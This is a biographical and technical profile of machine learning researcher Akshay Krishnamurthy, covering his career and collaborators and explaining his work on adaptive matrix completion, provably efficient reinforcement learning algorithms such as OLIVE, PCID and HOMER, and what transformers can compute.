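# Akshay Krishnamurthy: career and research, from interactive learning to language models

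## Career, collaborators and public statements

Akshay Krishnamurthy is a computer scientist who works on the theory of machine learning at Microsoft Research in New York City. Microsoft Research listed him as a senior principal research manager in late July 2026. His main subject is interactive learning, in which an algorithm's choices determine which data it gets next. His early papers applied the idea to measurement problems, such as deciding which entries of a mostly empty table to look up. From about 2016 he worked mainly on reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by acting and seeing what rewards follow. Since about 2023 a growing share of his papers has dealt with language models.

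### Education and posts

Krishnamurthy studied electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. In a 2020 Microsoft Research podcast, he recalled being more interested in entrepreneurship than research at first. He worked on start-up projects in his dorm room and did internships at young technology companies, which he turned out not to like. An undergraduate research project and a summer of research with a professor in Tel Aviv led him towards graduate school.

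His two earliest papers, both from 2010, have little to do with his later work. One, a web security paper with Adrian Mettler and David Wagner, is about privilege separation, which means splitting a program into parts that each have only the access rights they need. The other, a computational biology paper with Igor Ulitsky, Richard Karp and Ron Shamir, presents DEGAS, a method for finding biological pathways that go wrong in human disease.

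Krishnamurthy did his PhD in the Computer Science Department at Carnegie Mellon University, where Aarti Singh was his adviser. His thesis, *Interactive Algorithms for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (June 2015), is about learners that choose their measurements as they go. In the acknowledgments he credits the statistician Larry Wasserman, a member of his committee, as a primary reason for his interest in statistical machine learning. John Langford of Microsoft Research, who was also on the committee, had a large influence on his career over the next few years.

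By then Krishnamurthy already knew the New York lab. After an internship at Google, he had spent his last summer of graduate school there at the invitation of two Microsoft researchers, Alekh Agarwal and Miro Dudík. In his thesis he thanks Kai-Wei Chang among the people at the lab that summer. Chang and Hal Daumé III were the other coauthors of his first paper with Agarwal and Langford, which appeared in 2015. Langford then encouraged him to apply for a postdoctoral position and wrote him a letter of recommendation. After finishing the thesis, Krishnamurthy spent a year at the lab as a postdoc.

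Krishnamurthy was an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, from 2016 to 2018. He lists four courses there. He taught the undergraduate introduction to algorithms with Andrew McGregor in fall 2016 and alone in spring 2018, and he taught graduate courses on interactive machine learning in fall 2016 and machine learning theory in fall 2017. He also taught a course on information processing and learning with Singh at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2015, and one on bandits and reinforcement learning at Columbia University in spring 2022.

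He returned to Microsoft after two years in Amherst, again at Langford's encouragement. On the podcast, he mostly gave the people there as his reason. He said he had fallen in love with the lab as an intern, and described Agarwal, Dudík and Langford as role models who had given him the chance to succeed. He had been there, he said, for "three different stages of my life and I keep coming back". He had by then joined the lab as an intern, a postdoc and a researcher, which supports his account, although an employee can be expected to praise his employer on its own podcast. He was a principal researcher throughout 2020 and moved into management later.

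On the podcast, Krishnamurthy also described his work at the time, sorting the group's projects by how soon they might reach a product. The nearer ones, which he called translational, fed a reinforcement learning system that Microsoft already ran in production, mostly for recommendations. Product teams asked for features, and when nobody knew how to build one, the researchers spent six months or a year finding out. His example was a personalized news page. Choosing one story for a reader is fairly simple, but choosing and ranking ten is harder, because a hundred candidate stories allow about 6 × 10¹⁹ ordered lists of ten, far too many to try. The other projects, which he called blue-sky, were perhaps five or ten years from any use. For these, he started from the hardest problems in reinforcement learning and was not much attached to applications.

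The subjects of Krishnamurthy's tutorials and workshops, like those of his papers, have shifted from interactive learning to language models. He lists a tutorial on the theoretical foundations of reinforcement learning with Agarwal and Langford at the Symposium on the Foundations of Computer Science in 2020, and another on its statistical foundations with Wen Sun at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2021. He co-organized a workshop on active learning in 2015, Microsoft's Reinforcement Learning Day in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and a workshop on online decision making in 2022. In 2025 he helped organize two workshops on language models, one on the foundations of reasoning and one on the foundations of post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

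### Five ideas that recur in the work

Interactive learning is the broadest of them. An interactive learning algorithm collects data as it goes and uses what it has seen to decide what to collect next, whereas ordinary machine learning uses a fixed set of data. For example, a news site that shows a reader one story gets data on whether the reader clicks on it but none on the stories it left out, so a poor choice loses information as well as a click. In an article that Microsoft Research published in December 2020, Krishnamurthy compared interactive learning to the way children develop a feel for physics by pushing things off tables. He argued that they would not learn the same thing from watching videos of falling objects.

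A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. For a news site choosing a story for a reader, the situation is the information the site has about the reader, and the action is the story it shows. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. A reinforcement learning theorist can therefore work on language models without changing fields.

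Exploration means acting to learn what is not yet known rather than to collect reward now. Suppose a corridor has twenty junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and every wrong turn sends the walker back to the entrance. A walker who flips a coin at each junction gets through about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A walker who explores deliberately, remembering which turns have failed, needs at most 21 attempts, since each failure reveals the correct turn at one junction. This strategy requires the walker to recognize junctions already visited, which is a large part of the difficulty in realistic environments, where the same place rarely looks the same twice.

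In the podcast, Krishnamurthy borrowed a scheme from one of Langford's talks, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm needs three abilities: exploration, credit assignment (working out which of many earlier decisions led to a result) and generalization (using experience from one place in another). He thought that in 2020 the field had fairly mature methods for combining any two of these but no robust method for all three. The popular policy gradient methods, for example, handle credit assignment and generalization. They run the current policy, usually a neural network, with small random deviations and shift it towards the deviations that raised the reward. But they search only near the current policy. In the corridor they would do little better than flipping a coin, because no small deviation earns a reward until the walker reaches the far end.

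Sample complexity is the number of observations or trials an algorithm needs to reach a stated accuracy. Theorists usually express it as a guarantee that after *n* trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy the algorithm finds is within ε of the best one available. They are interested in how fast *n* grows as the problem gets larger. In a corridor with *H* junctions, the coin-flipper needs about 2ᴴ attempts, which doubles with each extra junction, while the methodical walker needs at most *H* + 1. When Krishnamurthy and his colleagues call an algorithm "provably efficient", they mean that they have proved a slow-growing bound on *n*. He was careful to say in the podcast that other algorithms may need just as little data, and that the phrase means only that he and his coauthors can prove it for theirs.

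Coverage is how much probability a source of data puts on the situations or answers that the learner needs to see. The coin-flipper's coverage of the far end of the corridor is about one in a million. Coverage matters even more when the learner cannot collect new data and must rely on records of someone else's decisions, because no analysis can reveal what happens in situations missing from those records. Coverage also applies to language models. If a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand tries, a thousand tries will include at least one correct answer about 63 percent of the time, and three thousand tries about 95 percent. If it almost never answers correctly, drawing more answers does not help in practice. Krishnamurthy made coverage the theme of a November 2025 University of Pennsylvania talk, *The coverage principle in language models*, where he used it to connect a model's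 first training on text with what it can achieve later by producing many answers and selecting among them.

### Collaborators

Almost all of Krishnamurthy's papers have coauthors, and the changes in who they are reflect fairly well how his interests moved. The following count covers 105 papers and recent preprints from the publication list on his website, and omits only one older preprint. Each paper counts under the year he lists, which for some is the year of a later journal version, and the recent preprints count in the last period.

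| Coauthor | Up to 2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Foster | 2 | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| John Langford | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| Alekh Agarwal | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Jordan Ash | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Aarti Singh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cyril Zhang | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Audrey Huang | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Chicheng Zhang | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All papers | 38 | 34 | 33 | 105 |

Singh was Krishnamurthy's main coauthor through graduate school, and nine of their ten papers together date from 2014 or earlier. From 2015 his main coauthors were Agarwal and Langford, often on the same papers, and he developed most of his early theory of reinforcement learning with them. Foster first wrote with him in 2018, on a paper about contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems such as choosing a single news story. Since 2023 Foster has coauthored 16 of his 33 papers. Judging by their titles,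 about a dozen of those concern language models or the closely related problem of learning to continue a sequence.

Chicheng Zhang worked with Krishnamurthy on contextual bandits and on choosing which examples to label, in three papers all dated 2020. Cyril Zhang is a coauthor on the papers about what transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can and cannot compute. Ash is also a coauthor on those papers and has written more papers with Krishnamurthy than either Zhang has. Huang's nine papers are from 2025 and 2026, and most are about training language models or getting better answers from them.

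Part of the change is due to Agarwal's move to Google in 2021. He had led the reinforcement learning group at Microsoft Research, according to a biography from IIT Bombay, where he took his first degree. Google Research now lists him in its Learning Theory team. Foster is a colleague at Microsoft Research, which describes him as a principal researcher of the New York lab who works out of the New England office. The explanation is less clear for Langford, who was still a research manager at Microsoft in December 2020. He and Krishnamurthy have a new preprint together, so there is no sign of a break. The number more likely fell because Krishnamurthy turned to questions about language models, which he pursued mainly with Foster and younger coauthors. These counts do not show who contributed what to a paper, and a very productive coauthor will rank high on anyone's list.

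### Public statements

Most of Krishnamurthy's public statements about the direction and risks of his field come from the 2020 podcast. He spoke there as a specialist in reinforcement learning, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

His main complaint was about benchmarks, the standard test problems on which researchers compare their algorithms. He called them amazing and credited them with moving the field forward, but objected that they mainly measure the quality of the final policy and give little weight to how much experience the algorithm needed to reach it. Because researchers work on whatever benchmarks measure, the field tends to neglect data efficiency too. An algorithm can practise for millions or billions of rounds in a simulated game, but not in personalized medicine or robotics. He and his colleagues were considering a set of tests that would put data efficiency first,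 in the hope that it might "nudge the community back to thinking about statistical issues". Such tests would have favoured his own kind of work, since data efficiency is his specialty, but his argument holds regardless because a method that needs a billion trials is useless when each trial involves a patient.

He openly said that his own approach might fail and the effort be wasted. Research that starts from theory is high-risk, he said, and he and his colleagues could push on for five or ten years and "then we just hit a dead end". One reason he gave was that theorists cannot guarantee efficient learning without assuming some structure in the environment, and the assumptions behind his group's best algorithms at the time were too narrow for the real world. Theorists might be able to keep widening the assumptions until they fitted most applications, or they might have to split the theory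 into separate pieces, each with assumptions suited to one kind of application. The size of the field reassured him, since other people were working on the same problems from other directions. When audiences asked whether the work would succeed, he answered, "I don't know, but like someone should try it".

The interviewer, Gretchen Huizinga, asked Krishnamurthy what could go wrong once such algorithms leave the laboratory. He replied that a lot of things could, and mentioned bias, safety and fairness. He added that his algorithms were a long way from use, that he would not encourage anyone to deploy HOMER (the newest of them), and that if deployment came closer he would take advice from colleagues at Microsoft who study these questions. "I don't claim to be an expert on those things at all", he said. His answer fits the blue-sky projects, but it left out a recommendation system he had described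 earlier in the conversation, which was already in production and to which his group was adding features. Bias and fairness are already a concern for that system because it chooses people's news.

Krishnamurthy hoped to help develop algorithms that need little data and work in practice, but he declined to predict their uses. He said people tend to imagine applications just beyond what present technology can do, and compared this to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the lamppost because that is where the light is.

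His later public appearances concern technical work. In a talk for the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute*, he discussed self-improvement, in which a language model evaluates and refines its own answers. According to his biography for the talk, he has recently been thinking about how reinforcement learning can improve generative AI. Ramani and Chari interviewed him for *We condense 20 years of AI learning into 90 minutes*, an episode of their podcast *Let's Dive Right In*. The episode notes describe his career and his work on efficient algorithms. No statement by him on the risks of AI has been found from after the 2020 podcast, but this does not show what his present views are.

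## Choosing what data to collect: from matrix completion to reinforcement learning

Krishnamurthy's thesis and his later work on reinforcement learning both study how much less data an algorithm needs when it can choose what to look at next. In the thesis, looking has no side effects, so an algorithm that looks up one entry of a table leaves the rest unchanged. In reinforcement learning, every action also changes the learner's situation, so the learner may have to plan many steps ahead to reach the data it needs.

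### Completing a table from a few entries

Matrix completion is the task of filling in a large table after looking up only some of its entries. Suppose a film service has a table with 1,000 films as rows and 10,000 viewers as columns, and can ask any viewer to rate any film. The task is impossible if the ratings are unrelated, so theorists assume that the table has low rank, meaning that every column is a weighted sum of the same *r* basic columns, where *r* is small. If *r* is 5 and the service knows the basic columns, five numbers determine all of a viewer's ratings.

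The usual methods choose entries at random before seeing any of them. They work well when the information is spread evenly across the table, but not when it is concentrated in a few columns. Suppose 9,999 viewers have the same taste and one has a completely different one. The other viewers' columns contain no information about the unusual viewer, so the service needs all 1,000 of that viewer's ratings. If it must choose entries in advance, it doesn't know which viewer is unusual and has to look up almost the whole table to be safe. Krishnamurthy proved in his thesis that for any method that fixes its choices in advance, there are low-rank tables it gets wrong about half the time, unless the number of look-ups grows in proportion to the size of the table.

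His adaptive algorithm goes through the table one column at a time:

1. Pick *m* row positions at random.
2. Look up the entries at those positions in the next column.
3. Check whether some weighted sum of the columns already known in full reproduces these entries exactly.
4. If it does, use the same weights to fill in the rest of the column.
5. If it does not, look up the whole column, add it to the known columns and pick *m* new positions.

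Every column that the algorithm looks up in full adds something new, so there can be at most *r* of them. For a table with *d* rows and *n* columns, the total is therefore about *dr* + *nm* look-ups. The thesis guarantees a perfect reconstruction with probability at least 1 − δ if

*m* ≥ 32 *r* μ₀ log²(10*r*²/δ).

The coherence, μ₀, measures how unevenly the information is spread across the rows. It ranges from 1, which is perfectly even, to *d*/*r*. The algorithm still assumes that the information is spread fairly evenly across the rows, because a column that differs from the known ones in a single row would usually pass the check in step 3. It needs no such assumption about columns, which is its advantage over the usual methods. Neither *d* nor *n* appears in the formula, so a larger table does not require more look-ups per column.

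But the constants are large. With *r* = 5, μ₀ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an *m* of about 9,800, far more than the 1,000 rows in the film example, so the guarantee is informative only for much larger tables. It also assumes exact data, while real ratings are noisy. For tables that are only roughly low-rank, the thesis has a second algorithm, which estimates the size of each column from a few entries and then samples the larger columns more heavily. The number of entries in its guarantee grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies that number by 16.

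In the thesis, Krishnamurthy also applied the same approach to other problems. His algorithm for sorting *n* objects into groups and subgroups finds the large groups from a small sample of similarities, then concentrates its measurements on the smaller ones. It needs on the order of *n* log² *n* similarities, while the standard method uses all *n*². He also showed how to approximate the delays between computers on a network by distances along a tree, without measuring most pairs.

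### From one decision to a hundred

In each round of a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a situation, chooses one of *K* actions and learns the reward of that action only. Choosing at random is enough for exploration. Suppose a news site has ten stories and shows each reader one at random. To estimate how a candidate policy would have done, the site keeps the rounds in which the policy would have shown the same story, about one in ten, and averages the clicks. It can use the same data to judge every candidate. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) gives the optimal number of rounds as proportional to *K* log(*N*)/ε², where *N* is the number of candidate policies. The dependence on *N* is logarithmic, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the data needed.

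This method fails when the learner makes many decisions in a row. With *K* possible actions at each of *H* steps, random play matches a given policy at every step only once in *Kᴴ* attempts on average. For example, if a combination lock has 100 steps with 10 possible actions at each, and one wrong action spoils the attempt, random play opens it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The lock calls for credit assignment, exploration and generalization, the three abilities Krishnamurthy listed in his 2020 podcast. A learner that has the first two and can recognize every position in the lock needs at most 901 attempts, because each failure rules out one of the nine wrong actions at one step. The learner also needs generalization if it sees each position only through, say, a camera, and no two images are the same. Without generalization, it would treat every image as a new position and could not use what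 it had already learned.

No algorithm can handle every such problem efficiently. Jiang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the number of attempts must grow as *Kᴴ* in the worst case, even when log(*N*) is small. They therefore looked for a property that many realistic problems have and that makes them tractable.

### Bellman rank and OLIVE

The property they found concerns value functions, which predict, for each situation and action, how much reward is still to come. If a value function is correct, its prediction at one step equals, on average, the reward received there plus its prediction at the next step. This condition is the Bellman equation, and the average amount by which a candidate value function violates it is its Bellman error. The error at step *h* depends on the policy that led the learner there, since different policies lead to different situations.

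For each step, one can arrange these errors in a table with a row for every candidate value function and a column for every policy that might lead to that step. The Bellman rank, *M*, is the largest rank of any of these tables, in the same sense of rank as in matrix completion. It is small whenever a few hidden states govern the environment. In that case, the average error of a candidate *f* after following a policy π is

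Σₛ (probability that π reaches state *s*) × (error of *f* in state *s*).

With *M* hidden states, *M* numbers describe the policy and *M* numbers describe the candidate, so the rank is at most *M*, no matter how many camera images are possible.

Jiang and colleagues used this in an algorithm called OLIVE, which starts with a list of candidate value functions and eliminates bad ones. In each round, it picks the remaining candidate that predicts the most reward and follows that candidate's policy. If the reward is as high as predicted, the algorithm stops, because no remaining candidate predicts more. If the reward is lower, the candidate must have a large Bellman error at some step. OLIVE collects more data at that step and removes every candidate with a large Bellman error there. Ignoring random noise, each elimination at a given step adds a column to the error table that is not a weighted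 sum of earlier ones. This can happen at most *M* times per step, so there are at most *MH* eliminations.

The number of attempts needed is, up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors,

*M*² *H*³ *K* log(*N*/δ) / ε².

For a lock with 100 steps, 10 actions and 3 hidden states per step, *M*²*H*³*K* is 90 million, which is large but far smaller than 10¹⁰⁰. The guarantee requires that the list contain a value function that satisfies the Bellman equations. The algorithm then finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the best policy derived from such a function.

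The amount of data OLIVE needs grows only with log *N*, where *N* is the number of candidates, so the list can be enormous. But the algorithm has to go through the whole list, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long. Jiang and colleagues called this OLIVE's biggest drawback, and they did not test the algorithm in experiments.

Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, showed that better programming would not solve the problem. The group included Krishnamurthy and the other four inventors of OLIVE. They asked whether OLIVE could run on standard routines for classification, linear programming and least-squares regression, which work well in practice. They proved that choosing OLIVE's next policy is NP-hard even in a small environment with fully visible states, where all three routines run quickly. Therefore, no short sequence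 of calls to these routines can implement OLIVE unless P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe.

The proof applies only to OLIVE and doesn't rule out other algorithms. In the same paper, Dann and colleagues presented another algorithm, VALOR, that runs on standard tools but requires deterministic hidden states, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) describes later work as an attempt to match OLIVE's data efficiency with more practical algorithms.

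### Block MDPs and PCID

The next step was to find the hidden states explicitly. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name Block MDP for a type of environment that several earlier papers had assumed. A Block MDP has a small number of hidden states, each of which can produce many observations, but no two states can produce the same observation. In a video game, for example, a character may stand on one of a few dozen squares, while the player sees a detailed image that varies from visit to visit. Each image corresponds to only one square, but the learner does not know which. With a decoder that maps images to squares, the learner could use older methods for small environments.

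The learner never sees the hidden states, so it has no labelled examples for training a decoder. It also must explore to gather good data, and it needs a decoder to explore well. The algorithm of Du and colleagues, PCID (policy cover via inductive decoding), gets around this by working forward one step at a time. For example, once it has a decoder for step 9 and a set of policies that together reach every hidden state at that step, it follows one of these policies, takes a random action and records the observation at step 10. After many repetitions, it trains a model to predict the decoded state and the action at step 9 from the observation at step 10.

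The prediction depends only on the hidden state, so it reveals which state produced the image. If a square can be reached only by going left from square A, the model predicts "A, left" for every image of that square. If it can be reached in several ways, the model gives the same mix of probabilities for every image of it. PCID groups observations with similar predictions and treats each group as a hidden state. It then estimates how actions lead from state to state, plans a policy for reaching each new state, and moves on to step 11.

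Du and colleagues proved that the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of hidden states, actions and steps, and does not depend on how many observations are possible. When hidden states change deterministically, they reduced the dependence on the permitted error ε from 1/ε⁵ in VALOR's bound to 1/ε². *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits them with starting provably efficient learning from rich observations. That is slightly generous, since VALOR came a year earlier, but PCID, unlike VALOR, could also handle hidden states that change at random.

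They tested PCID on combination locks with four actions and three hidden states per step. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method with little deliberate exploration, could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 attempts, even though it was given the hidden states and PCID was given only the observations. On the version of the lock that met its assumptions, PCID needed about five times as many attempts as a near-optimal algorithm that was given the hidden states. PCID did worse when they added noise that made the states harder to tell apart, and at the highest noise level it failed on a 40-step lock with random transitions.

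PCID has two weaknesses. First, it requires different hidden states to have clearly different histories. If two states are equally likely to follow from every earlier state and action, PCID cannot distinguish them by predicting the past. Second, its errors compound. The labels for step 10 come from the decoder for step 9, so a mistake in that decoder produces wrong labels, a worse decoder at step 10 and still worse labels for step 11. Planning can fail in a similar way because it uses a model of the environment built from the decoded states.

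### HOMER

In *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Misra, Henaff, Krishnamurthy and Langford replaced the prediction task with one of distinguishing real transitions from fake ones. Their algorithm, HOMER, also works forward step by step. It records transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation. It leaves about half of them intact and makes the rest fake by replacing the final observation with one from another transition. It then trains a model to tell the two kinds apart.

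The model has to make this judgment through a bottleneck that reduces each observation to one of a small number of codes. To do well, it must keep the information that determines which transitions are likely, but it can discard everything else, such as the lighting in an image. Misra and colleagues proved that, with enough data, if two observations get the same code when they end a transition, whatever leads to one also leads to the other, in the same proportions. A policy that is best at reaching one of them is therefore best at reaching the other, so the algorithm needs only one exploration policy per code.

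Errors do not compound in HOMER as they do in PCID, because its labels come from its own swaps, not from an earlier decoder, and so are always correct. HOMER trains a new decoder at every step and, as Krishnamurthy explained in the Microsoft Research podcast, throws the old one away. But it still depends on its earlier policies. If they miss a hidden state, the data for the next step will lack anything reachable only through that state.

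HOMER also plans differently, by training a policy for each code with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching an observation with that code. It trains each policy from the last decision backwards, so the later decisions are already in place when it trains an earlier one. This makes each decision a contextual bandit problem, which existing software can handle. The policies act on the raw observations, not the codes. Once HOMER can reach every part of the environment, it can find a good policy for any reward.

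Misra and colleagues tested HOMER on what they called a diabolical combination lock, with up to 100 steps and 10 actions. Each step has two good states and a bad one. Each good state has its own correct action, which leads at random to one of the two good states at the next step. Any other action leads to the bad state for the rest of the attempt. Memorizing a sequence of actions doesn't work because the correct action depends on which good state the learner is in. Opening the lock earns a reward of 1. Falling into the bad state earns 0.1 half the time, which can lead a learner to stop exploring early. The learner sees only a scrambled, noisy list of numbers instead of the state itself.

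The researchers gave each algorithm up to 10 million attempts and counted a lock as solved if the algorithm reached half of the best possible reward. A2C and PPO are widely used policy gradient methods. In one version of each, the researchers added random network distillation, which gives a bonus for observations that look unfamiliar.

| Algorithm | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| PCID | None |
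| A2C and PPO | 3 steps |
| A2C and PPO with the novelty bonus | 25 steps |
| HOMER | 100 steps |

The two good states have identical histories, so PCID merged them. It failed because its policies use only the decoded state and therefore had to take the same action in both. HOMER's codes for reaching states can merge them too, but this does no harm because its policies use the raw observation and can still take different actions.

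The experiment is good evidence that popular methods fail when exploration is hard enough, and that a novelty bonus only postpones the failure. It provides little evidence about how HOMER would do on ordinary tasks, because the researchers built the lock to have the structure HOMER exploits, and simple linear decoders were enough to read its observations. Krishnamurthy called it a "relatively toy experiment" and said HOMER won because it is "kind of designed to do so".

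HOMER needed far fewer attempts in the experiment than its guarantee allows. The first term of its bound is *N*⁸*K*⁴*H*/η³, where *N* is now the number of codes and η is the probability of reaching the hardest-to-reach state under the best policy for it. Even with only three codes, this is about 5 × 10¹⁰ for the 100-step lock, thousands of times the limit of 10 million attempts. Misra and colleagues had not tried to make the exponents small. They proved that the number of attempts needed grows polynomially, but their bound is not a useful estimate of how many a user should expect.

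### Beyond Block MDPs

The main limitation, which Krishnamurthy named in the podcast, is that HOMER and PCID depend so heavily on a small set of separate hidden states that "they don't really work in the real world". Many real problems have a hidden state that is simple but continuous. For example, the position of a robot arm with seven joints can be described with only seven numbers, but dividing each joint's range into 100 parts would give 10¹⁴ separate states.

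He and his colleagues have since worked on relaxing several of these assumptions. FLAMBE, a 2020 paper with Agarwal, Sham Kakade and Wen Sun, is about learning representations in low-rank MDPs, environments where the table of probabilities for getting from one observation to the next has low rank. Block MDPs are a special case, but in a low-rank MDP an observation need not reveal a single hidden state. Jiang and colleagues had already shown that such environments have low Bellman rank, so OLIVE could learn them from little data, but the computation was impractical. In the podcast, a few months before FLAMBE appeared at a conference, Krishnamurthy mentioned an unnamed new model "exponentially more expressive than the Block MDP". Low-rank MDPs fit the description.

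Krishnamurthy's website also lists a 2024 paper on rich observations with continuous hidden states, written with Yuda Song, Lili Wu and Foster. A 2025 paper with Gene Li and Ayush Sekhari studies the role of environment access in agnostic reinforcement learning. An agnostic learner looks for the best policy on a given list without assuming that the list contains an optimal one, whereas HOMER's guarantee requires candidates rich enough to express the right answers. Environment access refers to how the learner can collect data. For example, a program learning in a simulator may be able to return to a saved moment and try a different action, which is impossible for a doctor treating a patient.

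## What transformers can compute and where they fail

HOMER and PCID learn to recover a simple hidden state from complicated observations. In 2022 Krishnamurthy took up a related question about language models, whether a transformer can track a changing state while it reads a long input. The answer depends partly on the network's design and partly on what it learns in training.

### A fixed number of layers

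A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. These lists pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, lets each position collect information from other positions. It scores each position *j* for relevance, converts the scores *sⱼ* into weights, exp(*sⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*sₖ*), and takes a weighted average of the positions' contents. The second part is a small network that transforms each position's list separately. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the last position's final list determines the next token.

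*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats the number of layers as a constant, since a trained model has the same layers whether its input is ten tokens long or ten thousand. A computer can process all positions in a layer at once, which makes training fast, but the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out before it produces a token.

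A finite automaton works the other way round. It has a limited number of states, reads one symbol at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule,

*qₜ* = δ(*qₜ₋₁*, σₜ),

where σₜ is the symbol it has just read. Recurrent neural networks, an older design, have the same form and can imitate an automaton directly. A transformer with a dozen layers seems badly suited to the task, because an input of 1,000 symbols calls for 1,000 updates, one after another.

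### Shortcuts

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that far fewer steps are enough. Krishnamurthy was one of the five authors. Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, is the simplest example. An automaton with two states solves it by switching state at each 1:

| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
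| State, starting from even | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |

This takes eight steps. The first kind of shortcut combines instructions instead of updating a state. Each 1 means "switch" and each 0 means "keep". Combining neighbours in pairs turns the eight instructions into four: switch, keep, switch, switch. A second round leaves switch and keep, and a third leaves one switch, so the answer is odd. Eight symbols take three rounds, and 1,024 take ten.

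The same method works for any finite automaton, because two state changes in a row always amount to another state change. Liu and colleagues used it to prove that a transformer can simulate every finite automaton on inputs of length *T* with a number of layers proportional to log *T*. The width of these layers grows at most with the square of the number of states.

Parity has an even shorter shortcut. Attention can count the 1s in a single layer, and the small network after it can work out whether the count, here five, is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that a constant number of layers is enough for inputs of any length for all "solvable" automata, which can be built from counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that splits automata into such parts, much as whole numbers are factored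 into primes. In the general construction, however, the transformer's width grows faster than exponentially with the number of states.

Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer with a constant number of layers can track the order of five cups through shuffles of every length, if its width grows only polynomially with the length and its numerical precision only logarithmically. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with gates that take majority votes, and NC¹ contains those that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with simple two-input gates. Theorists expect the classes to differ, but this had not been proved when the paper appeared. If they do differ, no amount of training can overcome the limit.

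### What training finds

Because a shortcut can exist without training finding it, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random inputs of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of about 20 training runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new inputs of the same kind. The models had seen at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ or more possible inputs, so they could not have memorized the answers. They even succeeded at shuffling five objects. This is consistent with the limit, which concerns inputs of unlimited length, because 100 instructions can be combined in pairs in only seven rounds. However, reporting the best run makes the method look better than it is, since training was unstable and some runs got worse as they continued.

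The learned shortcuts failed on unfamiliar inputs. The parity models had trained on strings in which each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and their accuracy fell when the researchers changed those odds. A random string of 100 bits nearly always has between 35 and 65 ones, so a model that counts them has hardly any chance to learn whether 80 is odd or even. Accuracy did fall on unusual counts, which supports this explanation. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed at 100 percent in both tests because it only has to learn how each symbol changes its current state.

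These failures come from training, since the same transformer could in principle give the right answers. The researchers largely removed the failures by training transformers to output each state in turn and to attend mainly to recent positions.

### Flip-flops and attention glitches

The same five researchers then studied the simplest memory cell. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), each string is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" (w) stores the next bit, "ignore" (i) means the next bit does not matter, and "read" (r) must be followed by the bit most recently stored. For example, "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" is correct, while "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is wrong because the last stored bit is 1.

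A two-layer transformer can do this perfectly. Liu and colleagues trained models, typically with six layers and 19 million parameters, on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80 percent of the instructions were "ignore". Nearly all the models made no errors in 26,508 reads on new strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on strings with 98 percent "ignore" instructions, where the last write may be far back, and strings with only 10 percent, where writes are frequent. Most transformers made occasional errors on both kinds, in tests of more than 300,000 reads each, and the error rate varied greatly between models that differed only in their random starting point or the order of their data. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, given a twentieth of the training, made no errors in any of 100 training runs.

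Liu and colleagues call these errors attention glitches and suggest two causes. First, attention weights become diluted in a long input. If the correct position scores 5 points higher than every other, it gets 94 percent of the weight among 10 positions but less than a quarter among 512. Second, attention can concentrate on the wrong write. Dilution alone cannot explain the glitches, because they also occur when the last write is close by.

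Including the rare kinds of string in training worked best. With that change, 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors, and the rest had far fewer than before. More data of the original kind and longer training helped much less, and bigger models were not reliably better. Randomly blanking out half of the numbers that represent each token cut errors on the sparse strings about a hundredfold, and penalties that pushed attention towards fewer positions cut errors about tenfold. Across 10,625 transformers, no remedy other than broader training data eliminated the glitches.

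Liu and colleagues suspect that glitches cause some of the mistakes language models make about information in their own input. They did not test this directly. Models of the time, up to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, lost track of whether a light switch was on or off more often as the story got longer, but many other weaknesses could also cause this.

### Writing out the steps

The depth limit applies to a single pass through the layers. A model that writes a chain of thought, or a series of intermediate results, gets another pass for each token it writes and can use the earlier results as input. To track five cups, it can write down their order after each swap. Each step then needs only the last order and the next swap, however long the shuffle is. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that can write a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those that can't.

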